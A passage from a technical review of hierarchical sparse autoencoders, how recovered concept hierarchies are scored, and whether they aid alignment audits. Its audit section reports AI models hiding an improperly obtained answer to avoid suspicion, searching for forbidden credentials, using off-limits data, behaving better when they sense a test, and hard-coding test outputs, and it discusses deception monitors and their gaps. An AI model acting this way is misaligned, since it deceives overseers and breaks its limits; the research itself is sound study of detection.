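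The rows can't be used to rank the designs because the models, layers, dictionary sizes, numbers of active latents and measures differ. Bussmann and colleagues report how often a specific latent absorbs a first letter, while Luo and colleagues report the average share of the first-letter signal that absorbing latents carry. Comparisons within each row are more informative. In each, absorption falls when general latents have to reconstruct activations alone, but the comparisons don't consistently show that it disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, starts from the failures that remain after Matryoshka training.

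### One elephant in two dictionaries

Suppose a Matryoshka SAE and a Tree SAE have both learned the ideal latents, "animal" with direction **a** and "elephant" with direction **e**. In the Matryoshka SAE, "animal" belongs to the first group and "elephant" to a later one. In the Tree SAE, "animal" is the parent of "elephant".

The first input is "The elephant drank from the river", and the activation at "elephant" is **a** + **e**. The second is "The elephant in the room is the budget deficit". Suppose the model treats this as a figure of speech and leaves out the animal part, so the activation is just **e**.

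| | Matryoshka SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| River: active latents | animal, elephant | animal → elephant |
| River: error with "animal" only | 1 | 1 |
| River: error with both | 0 | 0 |
| Budget: active latents | elephant | none |
| Budget: final error | 0 | 1 |

The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE give identical strengths and errors on the first sentence, but only the Tree SAE's output includes the link between "animal" and "elephant". The Matryoshka SAE gives them as two entries from different groups. If a "water" latent from the first group were also active, the Matryoshka SAE's output would not show whether "elephant" belonged under "animal" or "water".

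On the second sentence, the Matryoshka SAE has "elephant" on and "animal" off, which correctly describes the activation. The Tree SAE can't do this, because it switches "elephant" off when the parent, "animal", is inactive. The exception ends up in the reconstruction error, where an analyst reading the tree won't see it. Further training could add a separate latent for the figure of speech elsewhere in the tree, but the link from "animal" to "elephant" would still appear to have no exceptions.

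### How much of the tree comes from the design

The main objection to these designs is that a Tree SAE, for example, would show that elephants always imply animals whether or not the model's activations had that property. Perfect coverage is therefore not evidence about the model. Any evidence has to come from what the design leaves to be learned in training, such as which concepts end up under which parents.

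That choice is only loosely tied to the model's own hierarchy. Suppose "animal", "mammal" and "sea animal" all sit at higher levels of the tree than "whale" and are active whenever it is. "Whale" could go under any of them and the gate would never block it, so the reconstructions and the loss would be the same. Its place would then depend on where reallocation happened to put an unused latent and what that latent learned there.

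"Whale" also needs more than one parent. Models A and B both put whales under "sea animal", so a Tree SAE could choose that parent for both. Both trees would be correct but incomplete, because they would omit the one link on which the models disagree. The missing parent wouldn't show up as an error, because "mammal" or "fish" could still be active on whale tokens without being linked to "whale".

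In practice, concepts often seem to have several parents. When Bussmann and colleagues linked latents from small SAEs to similar ones in larger SAEs, the result was often a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. They kept only each latent's strongest parent to make the diagram easier to read. The H-SAE can represent a whale twice, as one sublatent under "mammal" and another under "sea animal", but it doesn't link the two as the same concept.

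The feature forest provides some evidence against the objection. In the separately trained SAEs, which had no hierarchical constraint, parents were active in 66% of the cases where their children were. The constraint raised this to 77%, so much of the dependence was there without it. Luo and colleagues also found that the levels matched less well when every latent had to have a parent than when 20% were left without one. If the constraint could impose a good tree on any set of latents, leaving some without parents should not have improved the match.

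A more direct control would be to train a Tree SAE on artificial activations whose concepts are independent. Any parent-child pairs that passed the tests would have to come from the SAE's design, and their number would give a baseline for real activations. The gate could also be less strict, though each latent would still have only one parent. Cao and Thai suggest a soft gate mainly to reduce unused latents, but it could also let "elephant" stay weakly active in the sentence about the budget.

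## Measuring whether a recovered hierarchy is sound

A Tree SAE (sparse autoencoder) guarantees that a child feature is active only when its parent is, so a useful measure has to test something the design doesn't guarantee. It also has to depend on the links between parent and child features, unlike the usual scores for SAEs.

### Scores that ignore the links

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error and by how well short descriptions predict when its latents are active. Neither score measures a graph drawn from the finished dictionary, so reassigning every parent in the graph at random would leave both unchanged. When Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE on image encodings, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed one set of encodings best. It left 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for a plain TopK SAE, but its graph was empty.

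These scores are weak evidence even about single latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the latents' descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Latents from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens. A latent that only detects the word "whale" could therefore score well under the label "whale", even in a network that has learned nothing about whales.

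In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the SAE instead of the model, keeping the latents' directions or activation patterns at or near random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This baseline isn't purely random, because the mildest restriction only required each direction to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves considerable room to learn. The tests on artificial data give clearer evidence, since three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the true features.

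Label scores also seem unable to detect differences in nesting. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four levels, and label quality varied more within and between training runs than it did with the number of levels. Researchers can't validate label scores on artificial data, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues propose seven requirements for a hierarchy, most of which do depend on the links.

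| Requirement | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent stands for a concept that people can recognise |
| Increasing specificity | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Similar siblings | The children of one parent resemble each other |
| Activation implication | When a child is active, its parent is too |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as strong as the child |
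| Frequent refinement | When a parent is active, at least one of its children often is |
| Conditional correlation | The parent is stronger on inputs where its children are stronger |

As a stand-in for interpretability, they use the *monosemanticity score* from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). It is the average similarity between pairs of inputs, weighted by the latent's strength aᵢ on each input (rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

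monosemanticity = Σ aᵢaⱼ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ.

A latent for golden retrievers should score higher than one for animals, because pictures of golden retrievers are more alike. Grandien and colleagues therefore count a child as more specific than its parent if the child scores higher. But a latent that activates on unrelated images also scores low, so a low score can mean that a latent is incoherent rather than general.

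Sibling similarity is the cosine between two children's average encodings, where each average is taken over the 20 inputs that most strongly activate that child. Near-duplicate children score highest, so this measure needs a separate check for redundancy.

### The co-activation scores on eight inputs

The other four scores compare the strengths of a parent p and its children c on the same inputs:

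- implication = P(p is active | c is active)
- dominance = P(aₚ ≥ a_c | both are active)
- refinement = P(at least one child is active | p is active)
- correlation = the rank correlation between aₚ and the strength of the strongest child, over inputs where at least one child is active

In this invented example, two dictionaries have identical "whale" and "dog" latents but different "mammal" latents.

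| Input | "Whale" | "Dog" | "Mammal", dictionary 1 | "Mammal", dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Implication and refinement are the same in both dictionaries. In each, "whale" is active on four inputs and "mammal" is active on three of those, so implication is 3/4. "Mammal" is active on seven inputs in total, and at least one of its children is active on five of those, so refinement is 5/7.

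| Score | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implication, whale | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Implication, dog | 1 | 1 |
| Refinement | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dominance, whale | 1 | 0.67 |
| Dominance, dog | 1 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1 |

Only the scores that use activation strengths separate the two dictionaries. The first dictionary's "mammal" latent misses one faint whale. The second dictionary's "mammal" latent gets weaker as its children get stronger, and it misses the clearest whale.

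The weighted share that Grandien and colleagues use to draw their graphs also differs between the two dictionaries. For "mammal" and "whale" it is 14/15, or 0.93, in the first and 9/15, or 0.60, in the second, so only the first would pass their threshold of 0.9. Their graphs therefore leave out many of the worst cases before scoring. High implication scores for these graphs partly reflect the threshold, even though the researchers scored the graphs on separate images.

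### Six kinds of SAE on images

Grandien and colleagues used image encodings from three models: CLIP, trained on captioned images; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a small language model that also accepts images. For Gemma, they took activations at image positions. Each SAE had about 6,140 latents. The H-SAE has a built-in tree, and they constructed graphs for the other SAEs. The table gives averages over three training runs, and levels are counted downward from the most general latents.

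| SAE type | Latents in graph: CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 | Number of levels, CLIP | Latents at level 3 or below, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 833 | 854 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 465 | 1,096 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 428 | 639 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 245 | – | – |
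| H-SAE | 6,137 | 6,137 | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had essentially two levels. The exception was the deeper hierarchy from the Matryoshka SAE that has to reconstruct each encoding under several limits on the number of active latents. Its specificity rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all after that. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its latents were active together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-duplicates.

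The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well without hierarchical training. On CLIP, its children were generally more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But children often activated more strongly than their parents, the correlation between parent and child activation strengths was low, and many active parents had no active child.

The H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its parents and children were active together, as the design requires, but the children were seldom more specific than their parents. One parent was active on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most strongly activated one child had nothing in common. Grandien and colleagues attribute the low specificity mainly to incoherent children rather than to a reversed hierarchy. The rule that every active parent must activate a child may contribute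 to this.

No single score is enough to accept a hierarchy. Masked cosine similarity produced a back-to-front graph for the matching-pursuit SAE on CLIP. That graph scored 0.94 on dominance and 0.80 on sibling similarity, although its parents were active in only 12% of the cases where their children were.

### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent latent is inactive when its child is active. Grandien and colleagues use the term *soft absorption* for cases where both latents are active but the parent's activation is weaker when the child's is stronger, as in the second dictionary above.

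The elephant example shows how this can happen. Suppose the "animal" latent has encoder direction **a** − 0.5**e**, partway to full absorption, and the activation is **a** + q**e**, where q is the strength of the elephant part. The "animal" latent then has strength 1 − 0.5q. The "elephant" latent accounts for the rest of the activation, with direction (0.5**a** + **e**)/1.12 and strength 1.12q.

| Elephant part q | True animal part | "Animal" latent | "Elephant" latent |
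|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.79 |

The reconstruction is perfect every time, and so is implication, since the animal latent is active whenever the elephant latent is. But the animal latent is only weakly active on the clearest elephants, so its strength wrongly suggests that they are barely animals. An L1 penalty rewards this arrangement, as it does full absorption. A TopK limit doesn't, because both latents still count as active, so it is less clear why soft absorption appears in TopK SAEs.

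A low score on dominance or correlation doesn't prove absorption. If elephants had activation **a** + 2**e**, a faithful dictionary would give "animal" a strength of 1 and "elephant" a strength of 2, and dominance would fail. Grandien and colleagues note that a model may have higher confidence that an object is an egg than that a chicken laid it. They therefore expect dominance to hold only on average. Correlation would be around zero in a faithful dictionary if the two strengths varied independently.

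Negative correlations are more informative. The average correlation was above zero for every type of SAE, but each type had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation. These negative correlations could still come from the encodings rather than the SAE. Researchers could check by training a probe for the parent concept and applying it to the same inputs. If the probe's output stays level while the latent's strength falls, the SAE is responsible.

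### From images to text

All these results come from images, so applying them to text is an inference. The trends were similar across the three encoders, which suggests the problems come from how SAEs are trained. Ordinary absorption is also well documented in text.

However, these results may not transfer to text, because a CLIP encoding covers a whole scene, whereas an SAE for text usually encodes one token at a time. Even the Gemma-4 activations came from images with no accompanying text. The H-SAE result is the least safe to apply to text, because Muchane and colleagues' text examples included sensible links. Grandien and colleagues list other kinds of data as a next step.

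### Trees that are known in advance

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know the correct trees in their artificial benchmark, so they can match each latent to a true feature. They then compute F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88, while probes trained on the true answers averaged 0.97.

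These scores measure latents, but the same data could also test the links between them. Each child's strength in the benchmark scales with its parent's, so a faithful dictionary should show a positive conditional correlation between the two, and a negative one would be evidence of soft absorption. The benchmark can't test whether a method recovers features that aren't directions, or features with two parents, such as "whale", because it contains neither.

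Researchers can also train a known hierarchy into a real language model, as *Latent Taxonomies* did with invented entities. Clustering recovered the tree only after this training, so the clustering method and the entities' names can't explain the result. Researchers could also train in an unusual link, such as whales under fish, and check which tools find it.

To check a recovered hierarchy of existing concepts, researchers need a reference such as WordNet. Peng and colleagues count how many categories and parent-child pairs from reference hierarchies an SAE recovers with an F1 above 0.6 on held-out examples. This is a good test of whether the SAE has latents for both the parent and the child, which is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the link between them.

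*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) adds controls against chance matches. Zhang chooses a statistic using some WordNet families, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, then applies it unchanged to other families. Zhang also compares real families with ones whose siblings are chosen at random.

Grandien and colleagues checked their measures against ImageNet's hierarchy of image categories. The specificity score matched 94% of the hierarchy's parent-child links, and sibling similarity averaged 0.86. The 94% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a made-up category combining whales, teapots and buses would also contain more varied images than "whale" alone, and so would probably count as a parent of "whale" under this score.

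The monosemanticity paper compared a Matryoshka SAE with a tree of species. It used groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, matching the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the tree. For each latent, it took the 16 images that activated the latent most strongly and measured the depth of their species' lowest common ancestor in the tree. Latents in later groups tended to be narrower. This shows that the levels run from coarse to fine, but the comparison doesn't test which latents belong under which, so placing a latent for sparrows under one for fungi wouldn't change the result.

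### Asking people

People can judge the links in a hierarchy without a complete taxonomy. *CFM* showed people 990 linked pairs of visual concepts and 110 random pairs, with five people per question. Most of the linked pairs were rated "mostly" or "fully" related, the two highest ratings. The study excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3 out of 5, which guarantees low ratings for the random pairs and makes them less useful as a baseline. Participants also judged only whether the concepts were related, so a high rating doesn't show which one is the parent.

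To test the direction of the graph's links, they gave 1,000 linked pairs of concepts to GPT-5.5. It rated both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear direction in 376 of those. That direction matched the graph's in 300 pairs, which is 80% of the pairs with a clear direction but 30% of all pairs tested.

### When the human taxonomy is the wrong standard

*Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (2018) warns that errors in a reference taxonomy affect the score, and that it is unclear how to judge relations missing from the reference. Even a perfect reference is a problem when the aim is to learn a model's own hierarchy. Suppose one tool correctly reports that Model B puts whales under fish, while another wrongly reports that it puts them under mammals. Scoring against WordNet would favour the second tool, even though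 it misses the error that an auditor needs to find.

The CLIP latent for "pool" is a real example of this problem, since its children include both swimming pools and billiards. A comparison with WordNet would count billiards as a mistake, but the grouping may accurately describe how CLIP, which learned from captions, arranges these images. Grandien and colleagues measure similarity with the encoder's own vectors, so their scores can be high for such a grouping, but this means the vectors that produced the hierarchy are also used to help evaluate it.

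Replacing the reference with a language model has the same problem. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2025) proposes two scores that need no reference taxonomy. One measures whether concepts that are close in the taxonomy also have similar meanings. The other uses a model trained to recognise logical implication to check each link. Both agreed well with reference-based scores on five taxonomies. But a checker with ordinary knowledge of animals would reject "a whale is a fish" even if Model B had learned that link.

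Absorption rates also depend on human categories. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 latents that had absorbed a first letter and found that none fell under its supposed parent. In one SAE, the latent for "starts with S" activated on only 77% of such words, and 24% of its activations were on other tokens. The paper concludes that an absorbing latent and its supposed parent are overlapping concepts rather than child and parent. If "falling under" a parent means being active only when the parent is, this result is nearly guaranteed, because an absorbing latent is by definition active when the parent is inactive. The model may still use the human category, as the earlier experiment on "short" showed for "starts with S".

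A mismatch with WordNet can mean that the tool failed, that WordNet is incomplete, or that the model really does organise the concepts differently. To test the "pool" example, researchers could remove the parent concept's direction from CLIP's encodings and check whether images of swimming pools and billiard tables both become harder to match with their captions. If only the swimming pools are affected, the link to billiards is probably an artefact of the SAE.

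### Which measures test whether the model uses the links

None of Grandien and colleagues' seven scores tests whether the model uses the recovered hierarchy, and neither does agreement with WordNet or human judges. An SAE's latents describe the activations, but the model's later layers don't take the latents as input. A "mammal" latent could therefore be active on every whale token without affecting any of the model's answers about whales. Artificial data can't test this either, because it involves no model.

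Of the studies above, Zhang comes closest to testing whether a model uses the recovered hierarchy. Adding a family's direction to the model's activations made words for the parent category more likely, reversing the direction made them less likely, and random directions had no effect. This shows that the direction affects the model's output, but a test of property inheritance would be needed to show that the model applies what it learns about fruit to apples.

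On a standard test of causal editing, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and their fully trained ones scored 0.72. A causal test of a hierarchy should therefore include two baselines, a partly random SAE and a wrong parent that is active about as often as the real one.

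## What an alignment audit gains from a concept hierarchy

An alignment audit is a search for hidden aims or unsafe dispositions in a model, usually before release. An auditor with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can look up latents for "deception" or "this is a test", check when they are active and change them. There are four arguments that the auditor also needs the links between latents. Links could show which narrower latents to watch when a general one doesn't activate (coverage), and whether training has made a model avoid deception in general or only one kind (scope). They could also show when a familiar concept has an unexpected parent (placement), and which latents to change together (consistent intervention).

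### Coverage: when "deception" stays silent

A "deception" latent can be inactive on a lie because a narrower latent has absorbed its role. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents with deception labels failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It calls the observations preliminary and suggests that the automatic labels missed the relevant patterns or that the lying came from computations spread over many features. Absorption would also produce this failure.

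Narrow latents can be enough when an auditor already knows where to look. Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, analysed a case in which an early version had instructions not to read certain database records. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway, and the model submitted it with a widened confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Latents for cheating, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active during the episode, so the researchers didn't need a general "deception" latent. But they were reading one suspicious transcript closely, whereas an automatic monitor has to work from a list of latents that someone chose in advance.

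### One latent or the whole family

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are deceptive. The "deception" latent should be active on all 1,000, but six child latents have absorbed 300 of them, 50 each. The parent is also active on 0.5% of the 99,000 honest responses and each child on 0.2%, with no overlap between latents.

| Latents in the monitor | Deceptive responses caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
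|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 700 | 300 | 495 | 59% |
| Parent and all six children | 1,000 | 0 | 1,683 | 37% |
| Parent and four of the children | 900 | 100 | 1,287 | 41% |

The whole family catches 300 more deceptive responses but raises 1,188 more false alarms, or about four for each extra catch. This ratio depends heavily on how common deception is. If only 100 of the 100,000 responses were deceptive, the family would catch 30 more and raise about 1,200 more false alarms, or 40 for each extra catch.

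A fairer comparison gives both monitors the same number of false alarms. The family would then need stricter thresholds, and it would beat the parent only if it still caught more than 70% of the deceptive responses. Lowering the parent's threshold wouldn't catch the absorbed cases, because the parent's strength on them is exactly 0.

The last row of the table is probably the most realistic. Most methods find a latent's children by looking for co-activation, which absorption removes. A recovered hierarchy may therefore leave out the children that the monitor most needs.

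Absorption can stop a parent latent from activating but leave its direction intact, as with "animal" and the elephants. An auditor could therefore catch the absorbed cases, without knowing any of the children, by monitoring each activation's dot product with that direction. In a real model this would be noisier, because the directions of unrelated concepts overlap with the parent's, so a trained probe would probably work better. Coverage is a good reason not to rely on whether a single latent is active, but a weaker reason to recover a hierarchy, since neither method needs one.

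*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) built a monitor from a large family of latents without recovering any links between them. A search of the descriptions of an SAE's latents for words such as "lie" and "deceit" found 1,598 latents. The researchers pooled each latent's strengths over a response and trained a logistic regression on the results. This detector caught most lies even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them required a rate above 10%. On 99,000 honest responses, those rates would produce 99 and more than 9,900 false alarms, respectively.

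A keyword search would miss an absorbing latent whose description never mentions deception, just as the label "short" didn't show that its latent also carried "starts with S". A recovered hierarchy might reveal such latents, but only if it were built from more than co-activation.

### Scope: how far an aversion reaches

If a developer trains a model not to deceive, using mostly examples about faking test results, the model might become averse to deception in general or only to faking test results. Either way, it would pass any evaluation that resembled the training.

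Training does sometimes have narrow effects like this. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but didn't improve a separate alignment assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, did improve alignment, although these texts looked nothing like the tests. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

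Post-training can make some kinds of misbehaviour more common and others less common. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected transcripts in which the finished model had misbehaved and cut them off just before the bad action. Both the finished model and the version from before post-training then continued the transcripts. The finished model was clearly more likely to cheat on tasks and take unrequested actions, but modestly less likely to conceal things or act destructively. An auditor who tracked a single "misaligned action" concept could miss both changes.

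A hierarchy would help here if the model had a general concept of deception that an aversion could attach to. The evidence from probes is discouraging. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one collection of lies and truthful responses and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives results from about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters). Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random truthful response, so guessing would score 0.5.

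| Kind of lie | Probe on the response | Probe on a follow-up question | Follow-up probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false trait, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer on a hazardous topic | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

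The follow-up probes read the model's activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the prefilled answer "No". The last two columns use the same type of activation but differ in training data. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate lies from truth within each set, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another.

A score of 0.13 is worse than a failure to generalise, because the probe ranked the truthful response higher 87% of the time. It had probably learned something that accompanies lying in its training data but honesty in this test. For instance, an honest answer in the last row admits to dangerous knowledge, which the probe might score as more deceptive than a polite denial.

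Moustafa and colleagues found that probes in Gemma 2 27B performed about equally well on SAE latents and ordinary activations, so the latents didn't solve the problem. The models may still have a general concept of deception, since a probe can learn a shortcut even when a better signal is available. But an auditor can't assume that a latent labeled "deception" covers every kind of deception, or that an aversion linked to that latent does.

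Auditors can also measure scope without looking inside the model, by testing each kind of deception separately. For this they need a list of the kinds, but they don't need to know how the kinds are related. A recovered hierarchy would add to these tests if it predicted failures on kinds that nobody had thought to test.

Anthropic's attempt to explain the behavioural changes in Mythos Preview suggests that this will be hard. The effect of changing a feature often shifted during post-training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activation changed. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour explained more. They suspect that training examples reinforced closely related behaviour rather than changing something more general.

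### Placement: a familiar concept under an unexpected parent

Models A and B differ only in where they place whales in the hierarchy. An audit could encounter a similar difference in a model that places white lies under politeness rather than deception. A list of the model's concepts would look normal, but any aversion it has to deception might not extend to white lies.

This argument is the hardest to answer with a flat list, but it also has the least evidence from audits. The nearest example is a latent for "unsafe and risky code" in Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed its strength while the model was working on a task in which it had searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Moderately strengthening the latent made the search less likely, the opposite of what its label suggests, because the model refused the task more often. Weakening the latent also reduced the search, but in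 that case the model carried on with the task by ordinary means.

Anthropic's explanation is that the latent encodes both the forbidden action and a negative attitude towards it. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". So the latent's relation to other concepts helped explain an effect that the label didn't predict. But the similarities were small, with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three, and they show that the concepts are associated, not that one is the parent of another. The researchers also found them by comparing directions, which doesn't require a hierarchy, only a flat inventory.

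A single transcript can also hint at placement. In the database case, latents for rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active while the model reasoned that it had seen the answer by accident. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. The latents suggest how the model classified that act on one occasion, but not whether it classifies such acts the same way elsewhere.

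A systematic search for misplaced concepts couldn't rely on a fixed list of parents or treat a human taxonomy as the standard, because either could hide the surprises an auditor wants to find. Some links between concepts may not show up in shared latents, as Cowley and colleagues found for boiling water and 100 °C.

### Changing "this is a test" everywhere at once

Grandien and colleagues argue that steering with a flat dictionary means finding and changing many concepts by hand, while a hierarchy would let a researcher change a whole branch consistently and automatically. In audits, a natural test case is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

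According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during the model's training. In one example from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model was under pressure to improve a classifier and had access to user data labeled "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but when researchers inhibited only the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

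*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. Subtracting a single evaluation-awareness vector raised the rate to about 8%.

Anthropic also added up the activations of four evaluation-awareness features and used the total to classify 1,000 responses to scenarios that tempted an earlier version of the model to misbehave. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the total only weakly separated good behaviour from bad. Adding up the features comes closer to treating them as a family, but it doesn't use any links between them.

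For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the vectors included one each for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. The researchers made each vector by subtracting average activations on matched prompts. Inhibiting such vectors modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. These audits used both single directions and small groups of related concepts, but the groups did not come from a recovered hierarchy.

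A small example shows why one vector can be very useful. Let **t** be the part of the activation that all tests share, and let **u** and **w** be the parts specific to exams and staged temptations. All three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An exam then has activation **t** + **u**, and a staged temptation has **t** + **w**.

If the auditor builds a vector from exams alone, it is **t** + **u**. Projecting this direction out of a staged temptation leaves

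(**t** + **w**) − ½(**t** + **u**) = ½**t** + **w** − ½**u**,

so half of the shared part remains. If the auditor averages both kinds of test, the vector is **t** + ½**u** + ½**w**. Projecting that out leaves ½**w** − ½**u**, with none of the shared part. A single direction is enough here, provided that the examples cover the whole family. A hierarchy could help the auditor choose those examples. It would matter more if the kinds of test had no shared part, because no average would then stand for all of them.

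There is some reason to distinguish between kinds of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post, describes models that often reason about what an evaluation is meant to test. OpenAI expected them to behave better in tests than in production, but they respected warnings more often in production. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is about. "This is a test of my honesty" and "this is a test of my hacking skills" could therefore have opposite effects on behaviour, and a single evaluation-awareness vector would mix the two.

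### What audits find without a hierarchy

Auditors have found planted objectives without using any links between concepts. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide this. Four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

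AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each combination of model and tool.

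| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for raw text continuation | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many responses with a chosen opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model, though they helped with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. It asked about AI policy after the SAE showed it latents for AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the tools that need no access to activations did better, with 15 of 16.

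The benchmark also includes a behaviour with a limited scope, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but not to other users. No tool that read or changed activations helped the agent find it. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

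Simple methods have also done well elsewhere. Moustafa and colleagues found no clear advantage for SAE latents over ordinary activations. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, attempts to use maps of features for tasks such as lie detection have generally done no better than simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. His team at Google DeepMind has turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift towards immediate safety work, according to Lindsey.

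The case against hierarchies is strong for the audits run so far, but in those audits the auditor mostly has to find something that fits in a sentence, such as "the model flatters users". Naming a planted behaviour is easier than predicting how far it extends. Narrow training also changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally. They also cite a 2025 auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

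Methods that rely on what a model writes may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes reading activations more important, though a probe can do that as well as a hierarchy can.

One failure in AuditBench suggests where links between concepts might help. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE gave the agent a directly relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent missed its significance and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A link from that latent to "cheating" might have been enough, if the model's activations contained one.

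### A trial that could show a benefit

None of the audit experiments above used a recovered hierarchy. To test whether one helps, researchers would need models that have the same concepts but differ in a link between them.

They could train pairs of models on invented documents, so that one treats withholding a safety result as deception and the other treats it as ordinary confidentiality. They would first check that the two models behave differently in situations that the documents don't mention. Auditors would then predict each model's behaviour in a further set of situations, using one of these tools:

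- the best methods that need only inputs and outputs
- a probe trained on labelled examples of deception
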